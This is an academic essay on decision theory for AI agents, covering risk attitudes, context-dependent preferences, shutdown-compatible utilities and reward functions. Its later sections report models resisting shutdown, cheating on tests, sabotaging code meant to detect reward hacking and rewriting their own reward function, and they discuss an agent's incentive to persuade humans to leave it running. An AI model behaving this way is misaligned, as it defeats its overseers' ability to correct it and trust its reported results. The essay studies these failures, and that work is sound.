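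In every case, the agent maximises the expected value of its capped rewards. An observer who didn't know about the cap might infer that the agent liked or disliked risk for its own sake. The cap is a problem because the agent's principal, the person it acts for, may have to pay losses that the capped rewards leave out. For instance, a trading agent's task ends when a company goes bankrupt, but the owner may still be liable for the debts.

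Increasing the penalty for disasters does not help when the loss exceeds the agent's budget, because the agent ignores the excess. Ornia and colleagues propose raising the reward for a safer action instead. They prove that this can rule out a given bad outcome if some action shares no possible outcomes with the action that risks it. In the example, the designer could add more than 8 to the reward for a neutral response, and the assistant would ask for more detail. But asking is worth only 1 to the user, while a moderate answer is worth 7.

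Another remedy is to make the agent plan over a longer horizon, so that it loses more if its budget runs out. The smaller the difference in survival chances between the safe and risky actions, the more rounds the designer must add to the horizon. Planning further ahead takes more computation, and too long a horizon can make an agent with a small budget overcautious.

Ornia and colleagues also gave a version of the problem to five language models. Each started with $1 and could flip a silver coin, which always paid $1, or a gold coin, which was equally likely to win or lose $10. The game ended if the model ran out of money. In a three-round game, starting with gold gives an expected final wealth of $6.88, against $6.50 for silver, if the player never has to pay a debt. Three reasoning models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3) chose gold when told to think for as long as they needed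 and silver when told to answer quickly. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash chose silver. In a ten-round game, all five chose silver.

These choices fit the theory, but Ornia and colleagues present them as an illustration, not as statistical evidence. The prompt didn't make clear whether a player who lost would still owe money, and some models assumed that she would. In the ten-round game, Gemini 2.5 Pro counted the full $10 loss in the final round, although it had capped that loss in the three-round game. It therefore reached the predicted answer by a different calculation from the theory's.

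### One user or a hundred copies

Users and developers can disagree about risk even if they want the same thing and the agent has no cap on its losses. Suppose an AI agent can accept a bet with an even chance of gaining $200 or losing $100. The bet is worth $50 on average, but a cautious user may not want to take it. Now suppose a developer runs 100 copies of the agent, each facing its own independent bet. If they all accept, the expected gain is $5,000, and the developer loses money overall only if 33 or fewer copies win. The probability of that is about 0.04%, so it would be hard to justify refusing.

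Thoma calls the question of whom an artificial agent acts for the "moral proxy problem". The artificial agent might act for a "low-level" agent, such as the user who would otherwise have made the choice, or for a "high-level" agent, such as a developer or regulator who controls many similar choices at once.

The rescue centre's choice has the same structure as the bet. Compared with saving one person for certain, the gamble saves either two more or one fewer. A local coordinator who faces the choice once may reasonably refuse to gamble. A developer who sets the policy for 100 such choices can save 100 people for certain, or 150 on average by gambling, again with about a 0.04% chance of saving fewer than 100. The coordinator and the developer may agree about the value of a life and still want different policies.

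They can't settle the disagreement by coordinating, as drivers can when they all benefit from a rule that prevents traffic jams. Each rescue is independent, so a common policy doesn't improve the odds in any of them and only replaces the cautious coordinator's choice with one she would reject.

Thoma sees problems with both approaches. If the agent acts for its user, the developer could offer adjustable risk settings, or follow Buchak's suggestion that when choosing for someone whose attitude to risk is unknown, we should adopt the most cautious attitude that is still reasonable. This respects people's different views about risk, but the overall result will almost certainly be worse. If the agent acts for the developer, more people will probably survive, but a company or government will control choices that individuals used to make. A user may then have to live with having saved nobody because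 of a gamble she would have refused. It seems unfair to hold her responsible for this, or, under the first approach, to blame a developer for the extra deaths that users' caution causes.

The developer's case depends on the bets being independent. Copies of one AI system may share a flaw and so make the same mistake at the same time. In the extreme case, all 100 copies win or lose together, and the developer has an even chance of gaining $20,000 or losing $10,000. Running more copies then makes the gamble larger without reducing the chance of a loss.

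### How defenders of expected utility reply

Defenders can explain only a little of the user's caution by the curvature of her utility function. If her utility is the logarithm of her wealth, she should refuse the bet only if her total wealth is less than $200. Defenders can say that a richer user who refuses either has a more sharply curved utility function or mistakenly fears small losses.

A curved utility function can also favour different options for one choice and for many. Suppose the rescue centre's utility is the square root of the number of people it saves. For a single rescue, the safe option has an expected utility of √1 = 1 and the gamble ½ × √3 ≈ 0.87, so the centre chooses the safe option. For 100 rescues under one policy, the safe option has an expected utility of √100 = 10 and the gamble about 12.2, so the centre chooses the gamble. The same utility function therefore fits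 both the coordinator and the developer.

This reply works only if the coordinator starts counting from zero. If she includes even one person saved earlier, the safe option is worth √2 ≈ 1.41 and the gamble ½ × √4 + ½ × √1 = 1.5, so she should gamble. Her caution would then depend on leaving earlier rescues out of the total, which is hard to justify if all lives matter equally.

Defenders can also object that these choices are inconsistent, using an argument by the economist Paul Samuelson. If a person would refuse a bet at every level of wealth she might reach, adding that bet to any series lowers the series' expected utility, so she can't consistently refuse one such bet and accept 100. Thoma replies that the objection doesn't apply here, because the user faces only the single bet and the developer faces only the series. It would apply to a user whose agent makes hundreds of similar small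 bets for her, and Thoma accepts that such a user may have reason to be risk-neutral about each one.

Defenders of expected-utility maximisation can also use the money pump for independence to argue against Buchak's rule. A user who follows the rule can reverse her preference partway through a gamble, and so pay to prevent her own later choice, unless she is willing to stick to a plan. But an agent can avoid this pump by maximising the expectation of any utility function, including a sharply curved one. The pump therefore gives a designer a reason to make the agent's attitude to risk consistent, but not to make the agent risk-neutral.

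## Is it irrational for preferences to change with context?

An agent that maximises the expectation of one utility function always ranks any two options the same way. Many agents don't, and their choice between the same two options may depend on the other options available, the wording of the question or the role they are playing.

The simplest cases involve no risk. A menu is the set of options available on some occasion. Contraction consistency requires that an agent that chooses an option from one menu also choose it from any smaller menu that still contains it. Baccelli and Mongin (2021), in *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?*, state the condition formally. Let C(A) be the set of options the agent chooses from menu A. If menu B is a subset of A, and x is in both B and C(A), x must also be in C(B).

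For example, if the parts agent picks rail from a list of rail, road and sea, it should still pick rail when storms close the sea route. Any agent that follows a fixed ranking satisfies contraction consistency, because its favourite still ranks highest when other options drop out. Conversely, if an agent picks exactly one option from every possible menu and its choices satisfy contraction consistency, some fixed ranking produces them.

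### The last apple

In *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993), the economist Amartya Sen describes a guest who would like an apple. She takes one when the basket holds two, but politely takes nothing when it holds only one. Her choices are not confused, yet they violate contraction consistency, which requires that an option chosen from a larger menu also be chosen from any smaller menu that still contains it.

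Sen concludes that we can't tell whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the chooser's objectives, values or norms. A guest who cared only about eating fruit could make the same two choices, but she would have gone without an apple for no reason. A test based only on the choices must pass both guests or fail both. Sen later went further, answering yes to the question in the title of his essay *Is the Idea of Purely Internal Consistency of Choice Bizarre?* (1995).

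### Writing the context into the outcome

The standard fix is to describe the outcomes more fully, so that "taking the last apple" and "taking an apple and leaving another" count as different outcomes. The guest prefers taking an apple and leaving another to taking nothing, and taking nothing to taking the last apple. A single ranking therefore fits all her choices.

Baccelli and Mongin point out that after this repair the two baskets no longer have any apple in common, so contraction consistency no longer applies to them. If we may write every difference into the outcome, no choice can violate the axioms, as with the twitching robot. Filipović, in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, attributes this worry to John Broome.

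Broome's example is Maurice, who prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying at home. Maurice explains that it would be cowardly to stay at home when he could have gone mountaineering. We can therefore split staying at home into two outcomes, and his cycle becomes a ranking:

home instead of Rome > Rome > mountaineering > home instead of mountaineering

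The same trick would work for someone who had no such reason and never noticed the cycle. Broome's rule, like the one Gustafsson applies to money pumps, is that two outcomes are different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one of them. We could instead keep the outcomes separate but require the agent to be indifferent between them unless a difference justifies a preference. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Broome holds that a fully described option should not become more or less desirable just because of what we compare it with.

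Broome's rule makes the axioms informative again, but to apply it we need to know which differences can justify a preference. Many philosophers think rationality can't settle this, because any preference is acceptable as long as it fits with the agent's other preferences. James Dreier suggests asking Maurice whether he cares how staying at home compares with the particular trip he turned down. If he doesn't, his preferences are irrational.

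When an agent's objective is known, it is easier to decide which differences belong in the outcome. A difference belongs if it affects how well the outcome serves the objective. If the parts agent's only objective is to deliver parts, "50 parts by the route listed first" and "50 parts by the route listed second" are the same outcome. As Sen argued, we therefore need to know the objective before we can test whether the agent's preferences are consistent.

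Baccelli and Mongin doubt that rules like Broome's are enough, because such rules judge a redescription even when it is incomplete and unconnected to the rest of decision theory. They would rather develop each redescription with decision theory's own tools and then check whether the axiom still holds. In Sen's cases the axiom holds, but only trivially. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, discussing their paper, would keep the simple expected-utility rule and constrain the utility function instead. For the parts agent, the outcome could then include the list position, but the position could not affect utility.

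Bossert and Suzumura (2008), in *External Norms and Rationality of Choice*, keep the outcomes as they are and add the norm to the theory. They list the pairs of menu and option that the norm forbids, such as taking an apple from a basket that holds only one. A choice is then rational if a single ranking places it at least as high as everything else the norm allows. On this account, the guest always prefers an apple to nothing, but the norm sometimes forbids her to take one. The theory still rules out some behaviour. If she took nothing from a basket of two apples and an apple from a basket of three, the norm about last apples wouldn't explain the difference.

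However, Bossert and Suzumura don't restrict where the list comes from. If we wrote it after watching the agent, we could forbid every option it had passed over, and any behaviour would count as rational. To avoid this, we have to know the norm beforehand, which again means knowing what the agent is trying to do.

### Information, instructions and irrelevant details

In Sen's second example, a distant acquaintance invites someone to tea, and she accepts. If he offers her a choice of tea or cocaine, she stays at home, because she has learned something about her host from the second invitation, not because she is following a rule about menus.

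Expected-utility theory can explain this as a change in her probabilities, with no change to her utility function. Suppose that she assigns 10 to tea in a house without drugs, 0 to staying at home and −20 to tea in a house where people use cocaine. When the host mentions only tea, she thinks there is a 95% chance that the house is free of drugs, so going is worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 20 = 8.5. When he offers cocaine, she becomes certain that people use it there, so going is worth −20.

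Baccelli and Mongin cite earlier work that separates menus that carry information from menus that change the chooser's criteria, as the apple basket does. For an artificial agent, we also need to allow for contexts that should do neither:

| What the context does | Example | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Carries information about the world | The parts agent picks road over rail, but switches to rail when the list also offers an armoured lorry, which suggests that there are thieves on the road | Tell the agent in both cases whether there are thieves. Its choices should now match |
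| Changes what the agent is asked to do | It picks rail when the operator wants as many parts as possible, and road when she wants parts by noon | Give it the same instruction in both cases. Its choices should now match |
| Has no bearing on the objective | It picks whichever route comes first on the list | Keep the facts and the instruction fixed and shuffle the list. Its choices still differ |

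Only the agent that chooses by list order fails to serve its objective. Suppose rail delivers 50 parts and road delivers 40. If the order is random, the agent delivers 45 parts on average when it could always have delivered 50. Researchers have measured such order effects in language models.

The order of a list can itself be a clue, because people often put the best option first, so the tester should tell the agent that the order is random. An agent may also draw the wrong conclusion from real information, which is a fault in its beliefs rather than its preferences. Not every instruction changes the task. If a supplier sticks a note on a crate asking for delivery by sea, the agent should obey it only if the people it works for would want it to. We have to know whose instructions count before we can apply the test for a changed task.

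An agent can also use the order of its options to break ties, which does no harm if both routes deliver 50 parts. If the second route delivered 51, an agent that was only breaking a tie would take that route wherever it appeared on the list, but an agent with a preferential gap may still follow the order. Whether this is a failure depends on whether the objective ranks the two deliveries.

A long menu can lead an agent to choose inconsistently even when nothing on it is informative. Given two routes, an agent may find the better one, but given 200 it may stop at one that is good enough, which the economist Herbert Simon called satisficing. If it would have rejected that route in a direct comparison with the best one, it has violated contraction consistency. Tyson (2005), in *Axiomatic Foundations for Satisficing Behavior*, proves that a certain weakening of contraction consistency is equivalent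 to dropping the assumption that the chooser fully perceives its own preferences. The agent with 200 routes may therefore have the same preferences as before but fail to see which route it prefers. It still delivers fewer parts than it could, though a full search might not have been worth the effort.

### When an agent must care what the human wants

In some cases, a designer can't give an agent the right preferences without making them depend on context. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, prove this for an agent that a human may want to switch off. They describe each result by whether the agent shuts down and by what happens to its task, and they impose two requirements:

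- When the human wants the agent off, blocking the shutdown is always worse for the agent than another available option.
- When the human wants the agent on, causing its own shutdown is always worse for it than another available option.

They also assume that the agent's preferences about shutting down don't depend on its task, and that its preferences about the task don't depend on whether it shuts down, so that the shutdown command works like an emergency stop. If the number of possible task results is finite, the agent's utility is then the sum s + v, where s depends on whether it shuts down and v on the task. Proposition 6 states that, under this assumption, both requirements can hold for every possible task result if and only if s also depends on what the human wants.

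The parts agent shows why. Let v be the number of parts delivered, from 0 to 120, and suppose that s ignores the human's wishes. If the human wants the agent off, shutting down with no parts delivered must beat staying on and delivering 120:

s(off) + 0 > s(on) + 120

If the human wants it on, staying on with no parts delivered must beat shutting down with 120 delivered:

s(on) + 0 > s(off) + 120

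Adding the two inequalities gives 0 > 240, which is impossible. The conflict would remain even if utility weren't a sum. To meet the requirements, the agent must rank "off with 0 parts" above "on with 120 parts" in one context and below it in the other, and no fixed ranking of those two outcomes can do both.

The solution is to reward the agent for doing what the human wants. The bonus has to exceed the difference between the best and worst task results, so 121 is enough:

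| | Agent stays on | Agent shuts down |
|---|---|---|
| Human wants it on | Parts + 121 | Parts |
| Human wants it off | Parts | Parts + 121 |

We can also describe this agent as having one fixed utility function over outcomes described in more detail, such as "off when the human wants it off". Broome's rule permits this description, because a designer who wants an obedient agent has a good reason to prefer that outcome to "off when the human wants it on". Proposition 6 is therefore compatible with expected-utility theory, as long as the outcomes include what the human wants.

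### Learning from data that leave out the context

Developers often train agents on records of people's preferences. If the records don't include whether the human wanted the agent on or off, the agent can't learn the table. A person who sometimes prefers shutdown and sometimes doesn't will look inconsistent, just as Sen's guest would to someone who couldn't see how many apples were in the basket.

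According to Benavoli and colleagues, if the human's wishes aren't recorded, the agent will learn whichever preference is more common. Suppose 900 of 1,000 recorded comparisons come from ordinary working days, when operators wanted the agent to keep running. The agent learns that staying on is better and tries to block a shutdown when somebody wants one. If most of the records come from emergencies, it learns the opposite and may try to switch itself off during normal work. Recording the human's wishes helps, but with too few examples the agent may obey in some tasks and not in others.

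Trained models can also respond to context in the wrong direction. Benavoli and colleagues cite an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues, who told language models to allow themselves to be shut down. Most models were more likely to resist shutdown when this instruction was in the system prompt, which normally takes precedence, than when it was in the user's message.

Forcing people to choose can also make their preferences look inconsistent. A person who can't rank two answers may pick one today and the other tomorrow, and Benavoli and colleagues show that these choices look like random mistakes to a system learning her preferences. They recommend letting people report that they can't compare the options.

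### Putting shutdown first

To avoid learning the table from data, a designer could build in the bonus and let the agent learn only the value of its tasks. But a bonus of 121 is too small if the agent has two shipments to make. By ignoring a shutdown command it could deliver 240 parts, while obeying might leave it with no parts and a bonus of 121. With k shipments, the bonus has to exceed 120 × k, and k may have no limit. An infinite bonus doesn't work either, because obeying and delivering 50 parts would be worth infinity, the same as obeying and delivering 120, so the agent would have no reason to deliver more.

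Benavoli and colleagues propose a lexicographic utility instead, which ranks options as a dictionary orders words. Each option gets two numbers. The first is 1 if the agent does what the human wants about shutdown and 0 if it doesn't, and the second is the number of parts. The agent compares the first numbers and uses the second only to break ties. When the human wants the agent off, (1, 0) beats (0, 120) and would beat even (0, 12,000). Between options with the same first number, more parts is better, so (1, 120) beats (1, 50). They state in Proposition 7 that for a single task this gives the same ranking as the bonus. Unlike the bonus, it works for any number of tasks.

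These preferences violate continuity, because no number of extra parts can make up for any chance of disobedience, however small. Continuity is the axiom that money-pump arguments support least, but giving it up creates a practical problem, since a rule that allows no trade-offs is hard to follow when nothing is certain. Benavoli and colleagues give the example of a robot that ranks "do not kill" above everything else and so refuses to drive out for coffee, because any drive carries some risk of killing someone.

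They think shutdown is easier to handle, because the instruction is clear and people can prepare for its consequences, as when a pilot takes over from an autopilot. But a shutdown signal can fail to arrive. Suppose the chance of this is one in a million if the agent uses rail and two in a million if it uses road. An agent that first compares its chances of obeying will always choose rail, even if road would deliver a hundred times as many parts.

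Benavoli and colleagues also take the human's wishes as given and leave time out of their model. They acknowledge Thornley's point that an agent may give something up now to manipulate the shutdown button later. The lexicographic ranking doesn't remove this incentive. An agent scores 1 on the first number whether it stays on when the human wants it on or shuts down when she wants it off. If the agent can influence what she wants and compares the two cases, the number of parts breaks the tie, which gives it a reason to persuade her to leave it running.

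## Do agents trained on a reward function come to pursue it?

Designers rarely write down an agent's preferences directly. More often they choose a reward function and train the agent until it scores well. As with the content recommender, the reward may fail to express their objective, and the agent may learn to pursue something other than the reward.

### Can a reward function express any objective?

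Many researchers in reinforcement learning assume the "reward hypothesis", which Richard Sutton, one of the field's founders, proposed in 2004. It holds that any goal amounts to maximising the expected total of a numerical signal that the agent receives over time. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) lists the hypothesis as one of three dogmas that have shaped the field.

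*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) works out which objectives the reward hypothesis covers. It treats a goal as a set of preferences between lotteries over histories, where a history is the full sequence of what an agent observes and does. If these preferences satisfy the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, some utility function over histories represents them. We can turn this function into a reward by setting the reward at each step to the change in utility. Calculating that change may require the whole history, whereas the rewards researchers normally use are Markov, meaning they depend only on the latest step.

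For a Markov reward to exist, the preferences must also satisfy a fifth axiom, which Bowling and colleagues call temporal γ-indifference. Let t be a single step, and let A and B be two courses of events that could follow it. In terms of utility, the axiom requires that

u(t, then A) − u(t, then B) = γ(t) × (u(A) − u(B))

where γ(t) is a discount factor from 0 to 1. Putting t before both A and B may weaken the preference between them, but only by a factor that depends on t and not on what follows. Bowling and colleagues prove that preferences satisfy all five axioms if and only if the utility of a history is the reward for its first step plus the discounted utility of the rest.

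Preferences can be coherent and still violate the fifth axiom. Suppose that the parts agent's utility is the square root of the total number of parts it delivers, and let t be a delivery of 144 parts:

| Next delivery | Utility it adds if nothing came before | Utility it adds after 144 parts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 parts | √25 = 5 | √169 − √144 = 1 | 1/5 |
| 81 parts | √81 = 9 | √225 − √144 = 3 | 1/3 |

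The discount factor for t would have to be both 1/5 and 1/3, so no Markov reward expresses these preferences. The designer can fix this by adding a running total to what the agent observes. The reward for each step can then be the square root of the new total minus the square root of the old one.

The theorem also applies when the preferences are the designer's instead of the agent's. The reward then depends on what the designer observes, which may be more than the agent can observe.

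### A task that no Markov reward can express

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) gives a simple example of a task that Markov rewards can't capture: always move in the same direction, whichever direction that is. A two-state version, adapted from the paper's proof for a similar task, shows why.

Suppose a cart alternates between two junctions and turns left or right at each. Its turns don't affect which junction comes next. The designer is equally happy with "always left" and "always right", but doesn't want the cart to turn left at one junction and right at the other. Let r₁(L) be the reward for turning left at junction 1, and so on. If the cart starts at junction 1 and γ is the discount factor, its visits to junction 1 have a total weight of w₁ = 1 + γ² + γ⁴ + …, and its visits to junction 2 have a total weight of w₂ = γ + γ³ + γ⁵ + …. The four policies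 are worth:

| Policy | Value |
|---|---|
| Always left | w₁r₁(L) + w₂r₂(L) |
| Always right | w₁r₁(R) + w₂r₂(R) |
| Left at 1, right at 2 | w₁r₁(L) + w₂r₂(R) |
| Right at 1, left at 2 | w₁r₁(R) + w₂r₂(L) |

The values of "always left" and "always right" add up to the same total as the values of the two mixed policies. If "always left" and "always right" are both optimal, with value V, the mixed policies must also add up to 2V. Neither can be worth more than V, so each is worth exactly V. Both turns are therefore optimal at each junction, and so is any combination of them. Requiring only that both acceptable policies score higher than both unacceptable ones also fails, because the two pairs have the same total.

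Memory also solves this problem. If the cart can observe which way it last turned, the designer can give it a reward of 1 for turning the same way again. Bowling and colleagues attribute the original failure to a violation of the fifth axiom, because whether left is better than right at one junction depends on what the cart did at the other.

Such tasks are not rare. Abel and colleagues randomly sampled sets of acceptable policies in small environments, most with four states and three actions. In nearly every condition, Markov rewards could express only some of the sets, and the share they could express fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. They also give an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward function for a known, finite environment or reports that none exists. But a task may have a suitable reward function in each of several environments and still have none that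 works in all of them, so a designer who doesn't know where the agent will operate may be unable to choose correctly.

### Who supplies the missing memory?

A designer can add a running total or a record of the last turn only if she knows what is missing. *Cohering Reinforcement Learning* (Harutyunyan, Dabney and Precup, 2026) argues that agents often have to construct a useful state for themselves, partly by rearranging their surroundings. One of its examples, from the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers, is Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who finds his way to a museum by looking up the address in a notebook he always carries.

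Writing down an address earns no reward by itself. If a reward comes much later, a standard learning algorithm has trouble crediting the note for it, because the algorithm treats the effects of missing information as noise. Harutyunyan and colleagues conclude that maximising reward is not enough for an agent without a Markov state to learn intelligent behaviour. They propose a second drive, coherence, by which they mean a good fit between an agent and its surroundings. This is unrelated to the axioms of expected-utility theory.

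One could reply that Otto writes in his notebook because he wants to reach places like the museum, so the habit is a means to an end like any other. Harutyunyan and colleagues accept that the resulting behaviour may maximise reward, and even that it should, but they deny that this explains what drives the behaviour. Their strongest evidence is that developers of deep reinforcement learning systems routinely add extra training objectives to help agents form useful representations. But those objectives could just be ways to help agents maximise reward, so they don't establish that agents need a separate drive. The paper proposes to represent this drive by allowing rewards to be complex numbers, and leaves the full theory for later work.

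### One number for several objectives

In *Reward is enough* (2021), David Silver, Sutton and two colleagues went beyond the reward hypothesis by claiming that maximising a single numerical reward could give rise to all the abilities associated with intelligence. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues replied in *Scalar reward is not enough* (2022) that agents usually have several objectives and should receive a separate score for each.

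Part of their case is that a weighted sum, the usual way to combine scores, can't produce every reasonable compromise. Suppose the parts agent can send 100 parts to the northern factory, 100 to the southern factory, or 45 to each. With equal weights of ½, sending everything to one factory scores 50 and the even split scores 45. With unequal weights, sending everything to the favoured factory scores even more. A designer who wants both factories to keep running therefore can't choose weights that make the even split score highest.

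But she could set the reward equal to the smaller of the two deliveries, which is also a single number, so the example counts against weighted sums but not against every scalar reward. Bowling and colleagues proved that any objective that satisfies the five axioms can be expressed as a scalar reward, so a defender of scalar rewards can ask which axiom an apparent counterexample violates.

For a lexicographic ranking, such as one that puts obeying a shutdown command above any number of parts, the answer is continuity. For a limit on an average, it can be independence. Suppose an agent must deliver as many parts as possible while keeping its expected emissions at or below 10 tonnes:

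| Option | Expected parts | Expected emissions | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 10 | Yes |
| B | 80 | 14 | No |
| C | 0 | 4 | Yes |
| Coin toss between A and C | 25 | 7 | Yes |
| Coin toss between B and C | 40 | 9 | Yes |

The agent prefers A to B, but it prefers the coin toss that includes B to the one that includes A. Bowling and colleagues use a similar case to argue that constrained objectives don't always count as goals in their sense. A designer who must meet a legal limit on average emissions may reasonably answer that this is a problem for their definition of a goal. Money pumps are only a limited reason for her to change her mind, since an agent can avoid them by sticking to a plan.

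Vamplew and colleagues also give practical reasons for keeping separate scores. If the price of fuel rises, a self-driving car that learned from one combined reward has to learn a new policy. A car that learned about time, comfort, safety and fuel separately can give fuel more weight and switch at once to a policy it has already learned. It can also report which trade-off led to a bad decision, or request a person's help when it meets an unfamiliar one. Vamplew and colleagues acknowledge that these advantages don't refute the claim that a suitable scalar reward exists. An agent with separate scores also still needs a rule for weighing them, which its designers can get wrong.

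### Reward as a training signal

Turner (2022) argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that an agent trained on a reward function probably won't have reward as its main goal, even if the function expresses the designer's objective. The essay mostly concerns policy-gradient methods, in which an algorithm adjusts the agent's neural network after each attempt so that well-rewarded actions become more likely in similar situations. Reward affects the agent through these adjustments, which don't automatically make the agent think about reward, let alone want it.

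Turner imagines a trainer who presses a button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. During training, the robot's network processes information about rubbish and bins, so each press strengthens the computations that recognise rubbish and lead the robot to bin it. The robot may later discover what the button does. But if it has come to want rubbish in bins, it has no reason to press the button itself, because doing so would strengthen its tendency to press buttons and it would then put less rubbish away.

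Turner calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting reward. He rejects two common reasons for expecting training to produce such an agent, including theorems that guarantee certain learning algorithms will find the policy with the most reward. These theorems require far more exploration than any real agent could survive. People's brains also learn from reward, yet a person who never tries cocaine need not end up seeking it.

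The other reason is that training selects for agents that get a lot of reward. Turner accepts this, but points out that training selects equally for agents that get a lot of anything that always accompanies reward. If the agent gets a reward only when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object, training also selects for agents that seek red objects.

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports a failure of this kind in the video game CoinRun. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to collect a coin that was always at the far right of a level, past obstacles and enemies. When they moved the coin, the agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but it often ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. This failure became much less common when they put the coin in other places in even a small share of the training levels.

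Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. An agent's abilities carry over to new conditions, but it uses them for something other than the reward it was trained on. The reward function in CoinRun correctly rewarded collecting the coin and nothing else. But the coin was always at the right-hand edge in the training levels, so the algorithm couldn't distinguish between the two. We can't conclude that the agent wanted to reach the edge, because a habit of running right would produce the same behaviour.

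### When reward and the task come apart

The coin was at the edge in every training level. A commenter on Turner's essay objects that real reward functions rarely match the task so closely. If a grader sometimes rewards bad work, an agent that does whatever it expects the grader to reward will score higher than one that tries to do the task well. Training should then favour the first agent.

Turner argues that an agent will acquire other goals, such as putting rubbish in bins, before it understands how its reward works, and that an intelligent agent will protect those goals. This is plausible for a robot that starts with no knowledge, but less so for a language model, which has been trained on a lot of text about rewards and AI training before reinforcement learning begins. Thoughts about reward may therefore be present early enough for reinforcement learning to strengthen them. Turner noted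 that the essay did not analyse models with this kind of prior training.

Evidence about language models comes mostly from reward hacking, in which a model scores well by exploiting a flaw in the reward. For example, a coding model might store the expected answers to tests instead of writing a program that computes them. *Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025) compares the problem to King Midas, who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold and lost his food, water and daughter.

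METR, an organisation that tests the abilities of AI models, reported in June 2026 how much such cheating can distort a measurement. METR's "time horizon" is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes half the time. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the estimate was 11.3 hours when METR counted attempts in which the model cheated as failures, and over 270 hours when it counted them as successes. METR considers values above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so the upper figure is weak evidence of the model's real ability. But the gap would have been small if the model had rarely cheated.

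*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, a 2025 Anthropic study by MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, looked at how this behaviour spreads. The researchers gave a language model information about ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it by reinforcement learning on coding tasks from Anthropic's production training that were open to these cheats. One cheat was to make a program exit early with a code that the grader would count as success.

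The model learned to cheat, and around the same time it began to misbehave in other settings. For example, it cooperated with malicious users, and in 12% of trials it tried to sabotage code meant to detect reward hacking. In other runs, the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable. It still cheated on the coding tasks, but most of the misbehaviour elsewhere disappeared. Both versions received reward for the same tricks, so the reward function alone didn't determine what the model learned from them. This supports Turner's view of reward as a training signal.

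These studies leave open whether any of the models wanted reward. A model that cheats on a programming test could do so for several reasons:

| What drives the model | When cheating will make the tests pass | When it can also raise its recorded score without passing any tests |
|---|---|---|
| Passing the tests | Cheats | Makes the tests pass and leaves the record alone |
| Getting a high recorded score | Cheats | Changes the record if that is easier |
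| A habit learned in training | Cheats | Depends on whether training included anything similar |

Only the last column distinguishes between the explanations, and most evidence of reward hacking belongs in the middle column. A model's written reasoning doesn't settle which explanation is right. If a model writes that it wants a higher reward, it may mean only that it wants to do well, or it may be repeating what it has read about AI.

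An earlier Anthropic study, *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), came closer to a direct test. Denison and colleagues trained a model on a series of tasks that it could exploit in increasingly serious ways, from flattering users to altering a checklist, then gave it the chance to rewrite its own reward function. It did so in well under 1% of about 33,000 trials. This is evidence against a strong general desire for reward in that model, but weaker evidence about later, more capable models, which have had much more reinforcement learning. The low rate is also not entirely reassuring, because the researchers had never trained the model to rewrite its reward function.

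### Training that does not ask for a maximiser

Common training methods don't even aim at an agent that always takes the action with the highest reward. Developers who tune a language model by reinforcement learning often subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference policy, usually the model as it was before this training. The penalty limits the damage if the reward is a faulty proxy for what they want. If y is a possible answer, π(y) the probability that the tuned model gives it, and π_ref(y) the probability under the reference policy, training aims to maximise

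Σ π(y) × r(y) − β × Σ π(y) × ln(π(y) / π_ref(y))

The left-hand sum is the expected reward. The right-hand sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero if the two policies are identical and grows as they move apart. The number β sets the strength of the penalty. (It is the inverse of the β that measures how reliably a Boltzmann-rational agent picks the best action.)

At the best policy, moving a little probability from one answer to another can't improve the total. This implies that r(y) − β × ln(π(y) / π_ref(y)) is the same for every answer. Rearranging gives

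π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) × exp(r(y) / β)

Suppose there are two answers with rewards of 1 and 0, the reference policy gives each half the time, and β is 0.5. The better answer is then exp(2) ≈ 7.4 times as likely as the worse one, so the worse answer keeps a probability of 1/8.4, or about 12%. Three policies compare as follows:

| Chance of the better answer | Expected reward | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
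| 50% | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 88% | 0.88 | 0.16 | 0.72 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.65 |

An expected-utility maximiser whose utility equals the reward would always give the better answer, but a model that did so here would have gone further than its training required. The reference policy, which is the untuned model, can also matter more than the reward. If the untuned model gives the better answer 1% of the time, the best tuned policy gives it only about 7% of the time.

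The independence axiom implies that a lottery between two options is never better than the better of the two. The penalised total violates this, because it ranks an 88% chance of the better answer above getting it for certain. In *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, Pitis (2026) tries to reconcile policies that randomise in this way with expected-utility theory. He considers a closely related method, which adds a bonus for randomness in the agent's choices. For a fixed set of actions, this bonus leads to the same policy as a KL penalty whose reference policy makes every action equally likely.

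Pitis separates chance from choice. Independence applies to chance events in the environment, such as whether a storm closes the sea route. When the agent itself chooses, different axioms apply:

- The ratio between the probabilities of two actions depends only on the difference between their values. Adding a third action doesn't change the ratio.
- The probability of an action depends only on how much value the agent would lose if that action were unavailable.
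- A better action is always more likely than a worse one, and improving an action never makes the set of actions less valuable.

Suppose an agent has at least three possible actions, follows the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms for chance events and evaluates its plans consistently over time. Pitis proves that this agent satisfies the axioms for choice if and only if, for some positive β, it picks each action with probability proportional to exp(value/β) and values the set of actions at β × ln(Σ exp(value/β)).

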